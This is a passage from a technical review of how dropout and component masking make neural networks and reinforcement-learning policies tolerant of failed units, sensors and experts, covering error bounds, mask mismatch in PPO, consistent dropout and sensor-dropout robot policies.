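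Two other results suggest that networks can become robust without masking. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 images, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity by its mean and spread over a batch of examples, also made networks consistently more robust, although it doesn't switch off any units during training.

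All of these networks were classifiers tested on fixed images. A policy that has memorised one obstacle course might behave like the networks trained on random labels, and a policy trained on varied terrain might behave more like the others, but this is conjecture.

### Bounds on the error when units crash

Some limits on the damage hold however a network was trained. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, consider a network whose output is always within $\varepsilon'$ of the correct value, for a task that needs accuracy only to within $\varepsilon$. Crashes can use up the difference, $\varepsilon-\varepsilon'$. A crashed unit sends zero. If the network has one hidden layer and its units output values between 0 and 1, losing a unit changes the output by at most the size of that unit's outgoing weight. The network therefore tolerates any set of $N_{\text{fail}}$ crashes as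 long as

$$N_{\text{fail}}\le\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{w_{\max}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest outgoing weight. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that the bound is tight, because the crashes may hit the units with the largest weights on an input that fully activates them.

For example, suppose the margin is 0.1 and 100 units share a total weight of 1 equally. Each weight is 0.01, so the network survives any ten crashes. If one unit has a weight of 0.2 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.8, the formula gives 0.5, so the network is not guaranteed to survive even one crash. Many small contributions are therefore safer than a few large ones, but adding units does not raise the share that the network is guaranteed to survive losing. With 1,000 equal units, it survives any 100 crashes, which is still a tenth of the units.

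In a deeper network, an error passes through all the later layers on its way to the output. Let $f_l$ be the number of crashed units in layer $l$, $N_l$ the number of units in that layer, $w^{(l)}$ the largest weight coming into it, and $K$ the steepest slope of the activation function. With $L$ hidden layers, the change in output is at most

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\,K^{L-l}\,w^{(L+1)}\prod_{l'=l+1}^{L}(N_{l'}-f_{l'})\,w^{(l')}.$$

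In this bound, each later layer multiplies the error by the slope, the number of working units and the largest weight. With a slope of 1/4, 100 working units and a largest weight of 0.1, the error grows by a factor of 2.5 per layer. A crash three layers further from the output therefore adds almost 16 times as much to the bound. Masked training affects the bound only through the weights and the accuracy of the intact network.

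*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) bounds the average error from random crashes by replacing the largest weight with the mean weight. In the example with one heavy unit, the mean weight is still 0.01, so the average bound allows ten crashes. But losing the heavy unit alone can break the network, and ten random crashes include it 10% of the time.

They checked their estimate on digit classifiers with 48 hidden units, trained at drop rates from 0 to 0.3. Even at this size, testing every set of up to five crashed units on 60,000 images took about two months. The networks trained with dropout had smaller errors after crashes. According to the estimate, they could lose three units and keep the average error in the digit probabilities below 0.15, while the network trained without dropout could not. But three units are only 6% of 48, and five are about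 10%, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about damage beyond the trained rate.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) explains why many small contributions make a network's output more predictable when each unit crashes independently with a small probability $p$. It compares a network that averages $n$ equal units with one that uses a single unit. Both lose a share $p$ of their output on average, but the variance of the loss is about $p/n$ for the averaging network and about $p$ for the single-unit network. With 100 units and a crash probability of 1%, the averaging network's output typically varies by about 1%, while the single-unit network has a 1% chance of losing its whole output and otherwise loses nothing.

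El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that rare unit crashes leave a network's average loss unchanged, to a first approximation, if training has reached a minimum of the loss. When every unit's effect is small, random crashes act on average like a slight shrinking of the weights, and small changes in the weights barely change the loss near a minimum. The same reasoning should apply to a policy at a maximum of its expected return. However, it assumes crash probabilities of 0.1% or less, at least about 100 units per layer, and neighbouring units that compute similar functions, none of which holds for a robot's sensors.

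In a test with more frequent crashes, they switched off 5% of first-layer units in digit classifiers trained at drop rates from 0 to 6%. Networks trained at rates closer to 5% had smaller errors after the crashes. They also found that a layer with too few units can become a single point of failure, so a fixed number of units gives the most protection when no layer is too narrow. This matters for a policy that compresses all its sensor readings into a few units, because extra units before the bottleneck cannot replace one lost inside it.

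### The claimed threshold of 15–20%

Senysh and Bychkov (2025) give a much simpler rule in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, the source of the graceful-degradation theorem mentioned earlier. The rule, also stated as a theorem, is that a network trained at a drop rate of 0.5 keeps acceptable accuracy until about 15–20% of the neurons in a layer fail. They argue that fewer failures stay within the range of masks used in training, while more failures produce masks that were rare or absent in training.

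This argument is not a proof, and it does not support the stated 20% threshold. In a layer of ten neurons with a drop rate of 0.5, training removes three or more in 95% of draws and five or more in 62%. Masks with 30–50% of the neurons missing are far more common in training than masks with 10–20% missing. If the threshold depended on familiarity with the mask, it would be well above 20%. The theorem also does not define "acceptable", so no calculation could establish a particular percentage.

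Senysh and Bychkov's measurements are more useful than the theorem. Their regression network had two hidden layers with ten neurons each, so one neuron was 5% of all the hidden neurons.

| Hidden neurons disabled | Squared error, trained with dropout | Squared error, trained without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0142 | 0.0128 |
| 3 (15%) | 0.0168 | 0.0312 |
| 5 (25%) | 0.0211 | 0.0687 |
| 7 (35%) | 0.0398 | not reported |

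Dropout raised the error of the intact network by 11% but greatly reduced the harm from losing neurons. The error rises faster with each additional loss, with no visible break at 15–20%, and the largest single increase comes with the seventh neuron. The paper's conclusions give the degradation from four to seven failures as 10–30%, but its results show 30–180%.

All of these removals stayed within the trained rate of 50%, yet the error had nearly tripled at 35%. Morcos and colleagues' networks lost almost nothing up to their trained rate, but they had about 200 times as many units per layer, and their score was less sensitive to small changes in output. A classifier remains correct as long as the right class has the highest output, whereas even small changes in output affect squared error. A policy that outputs joint commands resembles the regression network in this respect, although sensor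 feedback may let it correct small errors at the next step.

### Average and worst-case removal

A percentage threshold also leaves out which units fail. Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order, so their curves show average damage, and removing the most important units first could make the decline much steeper. Those units are hard to guess. In the MNIST network, a unit's selectivity for one class had a correlation of only 0.095 with the harm from removing it. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was $-0.428$, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

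*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about generalised linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, as linear and logistic regression do. In the theorem's game, a statistician chooses the weights to minimise the expected loss and an adversary corrupts the inputs to maximise it. The adversary multiplies each input by a random factor between 0 and $1/q$, where $q$ is the keep rate. The factors must average 1 and be independent of one another and of the data. Because of these limits on the adversary, the theorem does not show that dropout protects against the worst removal, although the title might suggest it.

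Blanchet and colleagues prove that, whatever the weights, dropout noise is the most harmful noise the adversary can choose. The loss is convex in each factor, so moving a factor to the ends of its range, 0 and $1/q$, while keeping its average at 1 never lowers the average loss. The only way to do this is to set the factor to 0 with probability $p$ and to $1/q$ with probability $q$. Training with dropout therefore minimises the worst expected loss over all the noise the adversary can choose.

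At a drop rate of 0.2, the theorem applies to factors between 0 and 1.25, which includes sensor gains that drift independently between 75% and 125% of the correct value, with a mean of 100%. The expected loss on the training data under such drift cannot exceed the loss under dropout.

But the adversary cannot permanently remove the most important input, because each input's factor must average 1 and a factor that is always zero does not. It can delete an input with probability at most $p$. If losing an input adds 10 to the loss, dropout at $p=0.2$ adds about 2 on average, whereas a broken sensor adds 10 every time. The independence rule also excludes failures such as a damaged cable that disconnects three sensors together.

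Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to noise on the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer. Their proof does not carry over to reinforcement learning because a policy's return is generally not a convex function of its sensor readings. Their rule for choosing the drop rate is also meant to correct for limited data, not for unreliable sensors. The recommended rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training examples, but more training data does not make a robot's sensors more reliable.

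A weaker guarantee does hold for any policy if the mask stays fixed through each episode. Suppose the highest possible return is 100 and the average return under masks is $100-g$. Episodes in which component $i$ alone is missing make up a share $pq^{n-1}$ of the total. Even if they account for the entire shortfall, the return in those episodes is at least

$$100-\frac{g}{pq^{n-1}}.$$

With seven sensors, each dropped independently with probability $p=0.2$, a given sensor is the only one missing 5.2% of the time. If the maximum return is 100, an average return of 98 guarantees about 62 after the loss of any one sensor, but an average of 95 guarantees only about 5.

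In minimax feature deletion, which Globerson and Roweis proposed in 2006, an adversary deletes a limited number of features from each test example, choosing the deletions that do the most harm. Training minimises the loss under those worst-case deletions. For a linear classifier, the most harmful features to delete are those that contribute most to the correct answer. The worst deletions are harder to find for a policy, because its components interact and testing each combination takes whole episodes.

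Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, instead minimise the average loss over random deletions. A support vector machine is a classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of its decision boundary or too close to it. Chen and colleagues argue that the worst case is unlikely in practice and that training against it is computationally demanding. They report good results against strong competitors on the test that Globerson and Roweis called "nightmare at test time", in which features go missing after training.

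Good results on such a test do not show that average-case training also protects against an adversary. The invented policies A and B in the earlier table have the same average, but minimax training would select A because B collapses without the right shin sensor. If that sensor failed less often than the others, B would have the higher average, and an operator who could tolerate an occasional fall might reasonably choose B.

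### Losses that training cannot remove

Some of the harm remains however a policy is trained. Let $J^*(N\setminus\{i\})$ be the best return that any policy could achieve without component $i$. A policy's reliance on that component then splits into two parts:

$$J(N)-J(N\setminus\{i\})=\bigl[J(N)-J^*(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]+\bigl[J^*(N\setminus\{i\})-J(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

The right-hand bracket is the return that the damaged policy misses but another policy could get. Component dropout can reduce this part, at best to zero. For a policy that is optimal when intact, the left-hand bracket is the value of what only component $i$ supplied. Training can shrink that part only by making the intact policy worse, so a fall in measured reliance is not necessarily an improvement.

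In the earlier example with one exact and one noisy signal, losing the exact signal leaves a squared error of at least 0.5, however the noisy signal is reweighted.

The same applies to force. Suppose a leg needs 40 newton-metres of torque to hold a load, and two motors can each supply 25. Together they can hold it, but if one fails, the other is 15 newton-metres short. A policy might shift the load to another leg or put it down, if the robot and task allow, but it cannot make the remaining motor stronger.

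Training a second policy from scratch without the component gives a rough estimate of how much performance loss is unavoidable. If that policy does much better than the masked policy under the same damage, the masked policy has room to improve. If both do badly, the component may be irreplaceable, or the second policy may have trained poorly. Designers can make hidden units less critical by widening the network, but an irreplaceable sensor or motor needs a physical backup.

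## Why dropout disrupts reinforcement learning, and how the mask must be handled

A supervised network can use a new mask each time it processes an example, because the correct label is the same whichever units are missing. A reinforcement learning policy produces its own training data by choosing actions, and the algorithm recalculates the probability of each chosen action during the update. If dropout has drawn a new mask in the meantime, this calculation uses a different sub-network from the one that chose the action.

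Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, added ordinary dropout to policies in three open-source libraries and trained them on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They used PPO and, separately, A2C, which is an on-policy algorithm that adjusts the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, without PPO's ratio or clipping. In one library, five of sixteen A2C runs ended with returns of minus 30 million or worse, and all sixteen PPO runs stopped early with numerical errors. In another, every run finished, but dropout lowered PPO's return by 21% on average.

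### A change of mask looks like a change of policy

During a rollout, the phase in which the policy acts and collects data, it chooses action $a$ under a mask $m$. During the update, an ordinary dropout layer draws a new mask $m'$, so PPO computes

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m')}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)}.$$

Before the first update, the numerator and denominator of PPO's probability ratio use the same weights $\theta$, so the ratio should be exactly 1. If they use different dropout masks, it usually isn't, and PPO treats the difference as if the policy had changed.

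Hausknecht and Wagener measured the effect in two untrained networks, a plain three-layer perceptron and a four-layer GPT (the transformer design behind many language models). They took the most likely action under one random mask and computed its log-probability under another. Comparing each network's mean log-probability with the value without dropout gives a typical ratio.

| Drop rate | Perceptron: log-probability | Perceptron: ratio | GPT: log-probability | GPT: ratio |
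|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.83 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | 0.99 | −1.14 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | −0.86 | 0.97 | −1.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.93 | −2.01 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | −1.13 | 0.74 | −2.47 | 0.19 |

PPO usually clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. At a drop rate of 0.5, the GPT policy's typical ratio is about 0.31, far below that range, even though its weights have not changed. The typical ratio is outside the range even at a drop rate of 0.1.

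Hausknecht and Wagener report that the mismatch grows during training, so a perceptron that looks safe at a drop rate of 0.5 may not stay safe. One likely reason is that a policy becomes more certain as it learns. At that drop rate, changing the mask shifts the perceptron's preferred action by 0.12 on average. If the policy draws one action value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, this shift gives a ratio of 0.97. When the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the same shift gives a ratio of 0.49.

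Clipping then discards useful evidence. PPO stops updating on an action once its ratio has moved past the clipping band in the direction the advantage favours. At a ratio of 0.31, a bad action looks as if training had already made it much less likely, so PPO does not update on it. A good action still counts, but with less than a third of its normal weight. Without clipping, the ratio would correct for the mismatch on average, because it reweights actions chosen under one mask to match how often another mask would choose them. But that correction would be very noisy, and clipping removes part of it.

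A2C has no probability ratio to correct the mismatch between the sub-network that chose an action and the one being updated. When the new sub-network gives that action a probability near zero, the log-probability approaches minus infinity and the gradient becomes enormous. The largest updates therefore come from sub-networks that would almost never have chosen the action.

### Two ways to correct the gradient

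If the policy draws a new mask at every step, the policy that acts is a mixture of all its sub-networks:

$$\bar\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_m p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of drawing mask $m$. The policy gradient needs the derivative of $\log\bar\pi_\theta$. Differentiating the sum and dividing by $\bar\pi_\theta$ gives

$$\nabla\log\bar\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_m \frac{p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)}{\bar\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m).$$

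By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that the mask was $m$, given that the policy chose $a$. Suppose two masks are equally likely, and the action has probability 0.6 under one and 0.2 under the other. The correct weights are 3/4 and 1/4. A2C with ordinary dropout gives both masks equal weight, which is too much for the mask that probably did not produce the action.

This remedy averages over masks and needs no record of which one the policy used. But 100 hidden units have $2^{100}$ possible masks, so the algorithm has to sample some of them and estimate the weights. Hausknecht and Wagener tried this with PPO on HalfCheetah, and the gradient was too noisy for stable learning even with 100 sampled masks.

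Their other remedy, consistent dropout, stores the mask with the state, action and reward, and applies it again during the update. To show that this is correct, they treat the mask as part of the action. The policy then outputs the pair $(a,m)$ with probability $p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)$, and

$$\nabla\log\bigl[p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)\bigr]=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m),$$

because the drop rate is fixed and $p(m)$ does not depend on the weights. The environment responds only to the action, so the advantage $A(s,a)$ does not depend on the mask either. Averaging the update over masks and actions gives

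$$\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)\,A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)=\sum_a A(s,a)\,\nabla\bar\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The right-hand side is the policy gradient of the mixture at state $s$, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the advantages are accurate. Averaging exactly over all masks would give a less noisy estimate than using a single stored mask, but this is infeasible for a network of useful size. Storing the mask takes little memory because it is a string of zeros and ones, often smaller than the state.

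### How much performance consistent dropout recovers

The scores below come from Hausknecht and Wagener's HalfCheetah experiments. Each is a fraction of the same algorithm's score without dropout, averaged over three runs.

| Drop rate | A2C, new mask at update | A2C, stored mask | PPO, new mask at update | PPO, stored mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
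| 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Storing the mask prevents A2C from failing completely and roughly quadruples PPO's score at a drop rate of 0.25, but at 0.5 both algorithms still lose about half their performance. The loss depends on the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, consistent dropout reduced performance by almost nothing even at 0.5, while on the two-legged Walker2d, PPO kept only 40% of its performance. The GPT policy gained the most from stored masks. When the update used new masks, it did no better than random behaviour on HalfCheetah at any drop rate, but with stored masks it trained stably at all of them.

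The PPO comparison between ordinary and consistent dropout is not perfectly matched. PPO can include a rule that stops an update once the policy has moved too far. The new masks in ordinary dropout triggered this rule immediately, so Hausknecht and Wagener switched it off for ordinary dropout but kept it on for consistent dropout.

Stored masks also do not always perform better than new ones. On the Atari game Breakout, at a drop rate of 0.5, PPO kept 53% of its performance with new masks and 28% with stored ones. Hausknecht and Wagener observed that policies with stored masks could become overconfident in the Atari games. They suspect that a little mismatch helps PPO there by keeping its actions more varied.

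All of these scores measure training performance. Hausknecht and Wagener came closest to a removal test when they evaluated finished policies with dropout on and off. Switching it off raised the score by an average of 2% for policies trained at a drop rate of 0.1, 17% at 0.25 and 46% at 0.5. Policies trained at 0.5 therefore earned roughly 68% of their full score with half their hidden units missing at any moment. But the missing units changed at every step and none was removed permanently, so the figures do not show how these policies would perform after lasting damage.

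### One mask per step or one per episode

A broken encoder stays broken, so the objective over kept sets described earlier averages $J(S)$, the return when the same components survive for a whole episode. Training that redraws the mask at every step instead maximises the return of the mixture $\bar\pi_\theta$, which can differ greatly from that average.

Suppose a robot must take two steps to pass a pillar, either both to the left or both to the right. Dropout samples from two equally likely masks, one under which the policy always goes left and one under which it always goes right. The robot always gets past if the same mask is used for the whole episode, but it hits the pillar half the time if dropout samples a mask independently at each step.

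Redrawing the mask at every step can also make a task easier. Suppose a robot needs to read a sensor once at any time in ten steps, and the drop rate is 0.5. It gets a reading in 99.9% of episodes if the mask is redrawn at every step, but in only 50% if one mask lasts the whole episode. With per-step masks, a policy could score almost perfectly in training by waiting for the sensor to come back, which is useless after a real failure.

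Keeping the mask fixed for an episode also simplifies the gradient. Each episode provides an estimate of the gradient of $J(S)$ for its own set $S$, and the average over episodes is the gradient of the whole objective. The update must still reuse the mask from the rollout.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *NADPEx*, trained PPO this way four years before the term "consistent dropout" was introduced. To improve exploration, they drew one mask per episode, stored it and used it to compute both probabilities in PPO's ratio. A simulated robot that earns no reward until it crosses a distant line must keep trying one kind of movement for a long time, which rarely happens when single actions are changed at random. Keeping the same mask gives each episode a consistent style of movement. In the three tasks with such rare rewards, this method succeeded while random changes to single actions failed,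 and policies with higher drop rates learned faster or better. On standard tasks with frequent rewards, an initial drop rate of 0.1 was consistently better than 0.01 or 0.3.

NADPEx is unsuitable for preparing a policy for faults because it learns the drop rates along with the weights to increase return. As shown earlier, the slope of the masked objective with respect to a component's keep rate is the component's average contribution, so learning the rates tends to switch off dropout for every useful component. That is sensible for exploration, which should fade as the policy improves, but a policy that has to survive failures needs drop rates that training cannot lower.

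### Masked policies visit different states

The mask also affects which situations the policy learns from. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) point out that dropout during rollouts can cause bad actions that end an episode early, so the agent never sees the later rewards. They also note that dropout adds variance to the probability ratio and the critic's estimates.

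Selective noise injection turns dropout off in the critic and while collecting all the data. The update then mixes two gradients, one for the policy without dropout and one for the policy with it. The first keeps learning stable, especially early in training, and the second regularises the policy.

This design is reasonable for a policy that will run intact. But clean rollouts leave out the situations that matter most for a policy that may lose a component, such as the stumbles that follow a sensor failure. They also give misleading advantages. A long stride that works when the robot can sense its landing may be a bad action when it cannot, but clean rollouts only show the stride with the sensor working. Component dropout therefore has to mask the policy while it acts, even though this makes episodes shorter.

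### What the critic should know

If the mask is redrawn at every step and the policy has no memory, the critic does not need to see the mask, because the current mask affects the future only through the action and the next mask is drawn independently. If one mask is kept for the whole episode, the critic needs to see it, because the same position can have a value of 100 for an intact robot and 20 for a robot without a certain sensor.

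A critic that doesn't receive the mask learns values averaged over intact and damaged robots, which can train the damaged robot to choose the worse action. Suppose a robot can move to position X, worth 100 to the intact robot and 20 to the damaged one, or to position Y, worth 70 to both. If 80% of the training data comes from intact robots, the critic values X at 84 and Y at 70. An algorithm that uses the critic's estimates in place of later rewards will then train the damaged robot to choose X, and it will get 20 instead of 70. Using the actual rewards of the whole episode avoids this bias, but a critic without the mask still makes the updates noisier. The simplest solution is to give the critic the mask. This is possible even if the policy never receives it, because the critic is only used during training.

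Giving the critic the mask as an input is different from using dropout inside the critic's own network. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (2019) compared regularisation methods, including dropout, on continuous control tasks and found that regularising only the policy network typically worked best. Off-policy algorithms, which learn from a store of old experience, are an exception. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes, 2026) reviews one, DroQ, which uses dropout and layer normalisation in its critics. DroQ needed almost as little experience as a method with a large ensemble of critics, and used much less computation. A later method, CrossQ, reportedly achieved better results with batch normalisation. Regularising the critic does not make the robot more tolerant of faults, because the critic does not control the robot after training.

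### Failure flags and memory

Sensor dropout can avoid the mismatch. If the simulator zeroes the readings before they reach the policy, the algorithm stores the zeroed readings as the observation and reuses them in the update. It stores any failure flag with them. The mismatch then arises only for parts inside the network, such as hidden units and experts, or for sensors masked by a network layer that draws a new mask at the update.

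A flag's meaning also depends on how long the mask lasts. If the mask changes at every step, the flag describes only the current step, but a flag for a mask that lasts the whole episode indicates which components will be missing until the end, so the policy can use a suitable gait from the first step.

Memory can partly replace the flag. An encoder that reads exactly zero while the leg swings is probably dead, and a policy that remembers the last few steps could detect this. Training with episode masks rewards learning to detect dead sensors. Training with step masks mostly rewards remembering the last good reading, because the sensor will soon return. At a drop rate of 0.2, the chance that a given sensor is missing for five particular steps in a row is only 0.03%. A policy with memory might therefore do very well under step masks but fail soon after an encoder breaks permanently. This prediction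 follows from the training objectives and still needs to be tested.

Memory makes consistent dropout on hidden units harder too. The policy's memory depends on every earlier mask, so the update must replay the whole sequence. The advantage can also depend on the current mask, because that mask changes the policy's later memory, and this breaks an assumption in the proof for step masks.

### Dropout as a regulariser in games

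Most early work on dropout in reinforcement learning tested whether it helps agents play unfamiliar versions of a game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN, an off-policy algorithm, on one mode of an Atari game and tested it on others. According to Hausknecht and Wagener's summary, a drop rate of 0.1 combined with a penalty on large weights improved performance on the new modes, but training took longer.

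*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained PPO agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. Dropout at a rate of about 0.1 improved scores on unseen levels but slightly reduced them on the training levels. Hausknecht and Wagener later found that the code already contained a form of consistent dropout, which the paper did not mention. A reader who adds an ordinary dropout layer may therefore get worse results than the paper reports.

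Mohamad and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with agents that collect data with dropout off and learn with it on, so the acting and learning policies differ from the start. To correct for this, they run part of each update with dropout off, which brings the policy back within PPO's limits before it acts again. They tested the method on six games with generated levels, nine Atari games and a search for a small patch in a large medical image, mostly at a drop rate of 0.1. Dropout alone generally did worse than no dropout, but with the correction it did better, including on unseen levels and images.

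Two details weaken the result as evidence for dropout. Mohamad and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the training time and reported the better one, which for dropout tended to be the one with only a single pass over each batch with dropout on. They also did not compare their method against stored masks. In addition, every update ends with training on the complete network, which may undo some of the redundancy that the masks created and so reduce fault tolerance.

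All of these studies score complete networks, so they say little about removal.

### Language models and experts

Developers who train language models with PPO usually turn dropout off. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains that dropout stops the ratio from being 1 at the start of an update and makes the penalty for drifting from the original model unreliable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, gives the same reasons and warns that clipping could leave no gradient. This would happen only if every ratio fell on the side that clipping blocks, but losing part of the gradient is also harmful.

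*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) uses dropout to make a model's answers vary. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of $K$ answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. The model reasons by passing hidden states from step to step without writing words. Without dropout, its reasoning on a given question is the same every time, so all $K$ answers match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Jung makes the answers differ by drawing one dropout mask per answer and keeping it fixed through all the reasoning steps. The update regenerates each mask from a stored random seed of a few bytes.

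Jung proves that the resulting gradient is correct up to a factor of $1-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of answers in the group. The factor appears because the group average includes each answer's own reward, with weight $1/K$. With 32 answers the factor is 0.97, which only makes the steps slightly smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 27.29% to 29.01%. The gain is small, and the same base model scored 62.47% when it answered in ordinary text, so Jung presents the result as evidence that the method can work. The finished model also runs without dropout, although training optimised the average over masks.

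Mask mismatch also occurs in models without dropout. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many expert sub-networks for each token (a word or part of a word) and activates only the few with the highest scores, which amounts to applying a mask. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, explain that rollouts and updates often run on different software, and tiny rounding differences can change which experts the router picks when scores are close. They had one such model answer 2,048 mathematics problems and then recomputed its router's choices in the training software. About 10% of the router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

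The solution is again to store the mask and reuse it. This cut the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, a standard measure of how far they differ, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a similar model without experts. By 2026 the technique was in regular use. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, replays the expert choices over whole conversations. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries alternative experts during rollouts and replays those choices so that training updates the experts that were used.

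The proof for consistent dropout does not cover learned routers, because it assumes that mask probabilities do not depend on the weights. A router's choices depend on its weights and change as it learns. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the gradient bias that replay introduces. If the updated router would choose expert 5 instead of expert 4, replay still trains expert 4, and the router's score for expert 5 gets no direct gradient from that token. A policy that learns which of its parts to switch off therefore needs more than a stored mask to get a correct gradient.

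## Policies trained to lose sensors

*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of component dropout on whole sensors. It used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with no other cars on the track. The driving policy received three blocks of input: ten numbers for the car's speed, position, orientation, wheels and engine; 19 laser distances; and a colour image from a front camera.

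Sensor Dropout draws one mask value per block. With only three blocks, independent draws at a drop rate of 0.5 would leave the car with no input an eighth of the time, so the method instead picks one of the seven combinations that keep at least one block. If all seven are equally likely, each block is present 57% of the time.

The method also multiplies the surviving features by the total number of features divided by the number that survive, instead of dividing them by $q$ as usual. This keeps the sum that the next layer receives at about its usual size. The camera supplies 87.9% of the features, so when it is missing, the speed and position readings grow about eightfold. The network can adapt to this, but the car must detect which blocks are missing to apply the right factor. In their tests, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues assumed that it had already done so.

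A car that loses its camera halfway round a bend may jerk if its policy steers differently without images. To make such switches smoother, they added an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training:

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\sum_i\bigl(\mu_c(s_i)-\tilde\mu_{c^*}(s_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $\mu_c(s_i)$ is the action that the policy chooses in situation $s_i$ with sensor combination $c$, $c^*$ is the combination whose actions the critic currently rates highest, $\tilde\mu$ is a separate copy of the policy that provides the target, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. How much the auxiliary loss helped depended on the algorithm. With DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, Sensor Dropout alone reduced the variance in steering between sensor combinations from 0.333 to 0.030, and the auxiliary loss hardly changed it. With NAF, an off-policy method that has no separate actor, Sensor Dropout reduced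 the variance only from 0.118 to 0.082, and the auxiliary loss lowered it to 0.014.

Agreement is not always desirable, though. A car that cannot see the next bend should probably drive more slowly than one that can, but the auxiliary loss penalises that difference.

The paper's main result is that, with noisy sensors, the Sensor Dropout policy lost 9.8% of its score while a comparison system lost 51.7%. But the comparison system was three single-sensor policies and a controller that chose between them, so the gap mixes the effect of masking with the effect of combining sensors. The tests that removed sensors separate these effects better. A policy trained on all three blocks without dropout did badly when it lost the camera, and ordinary dropout did not prevent this. The Sensor Dropout policy could still drive with only the ten physical readings.

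Some direct evidence also suggests that masking evened out the policy's reliance on its sensors. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues compared how strongly its actions responded to small changes in the physical and laser readings with how strongly they responded to small changes in the image. A ratio of 1 means equal sensitivity. Sensor Dropout moved the ratio from 1.46 to 1.17 with DDPG and from 1.65 to 1.28 with NAF. However, sensitivity to small changes is only a rough guide to how much performance drops when a sensor is removed.

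### An encoder for missing cameras and body sensors

Peri and colleagues began this line of work with trials on the robot Cassie, then extended the idea to more sensors and harder tasks. Their Robust Multimodal Encoder (RME) treats cameras and body sensors differently.

Each camera has its own small network, which turns its image into a vector of 512 numbers. A transformer combines these vectors and collects the result in a summary vector that is always present. Without position labels, a transformer accepts any number of inputs in any order, so training can leave out a camera without using a stand-in value. A learned label on each vector shows which camera it came from.

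Peri and colleagues tried the same approach for body sensors, but training became unstable. On a simulated walker, only one run in five succeeded with the largest transformer, and none did with smaller ones. They therefore put all the body readings into one vector, with the zeros and failure flags described earlier. This leaves the transformer little to combine on walking tasks, and the policy's ability to cope with lost sensors there probably comes mostly from the masks and flags.

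To draw a mask over $M$ sensors, RME picks a random number from 1 to $M-1$, chooses a random subset of that size, and drops each sensor in the subset with probability $p$, so at least one sensor always survives. Subsets contain half the sensors on average, which makes each sensor's overall drop rate $p/2$. Because the subset size is random, losing most of the sensors is more common than it would be with independent draws. With seven sensors and $p=1$, six are missing in one draw in six, compared with about one in 18 if each sensor had an independent 50% chance of being dropped.

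### Masking against filled-in readings

Peri and colleagues tested the body-sensor version in two simulations, Walker and Cassie. Walker is a simple two-legged figure with seven sensors that could fail. They trained it on four tasks with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses that model to plan. Cassie is a two-legged robot with four joint encoders that could fail, and they trained it with PPO. They removed one sensor at a time and recorded the best, worst and average return.

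RME was compared with two ways of handling missing sensor readings in an ordinary policy. Zero-filling replaces the missing reading with zero. Learned imputation trains a separate network to predict the reading from the previous ten states.

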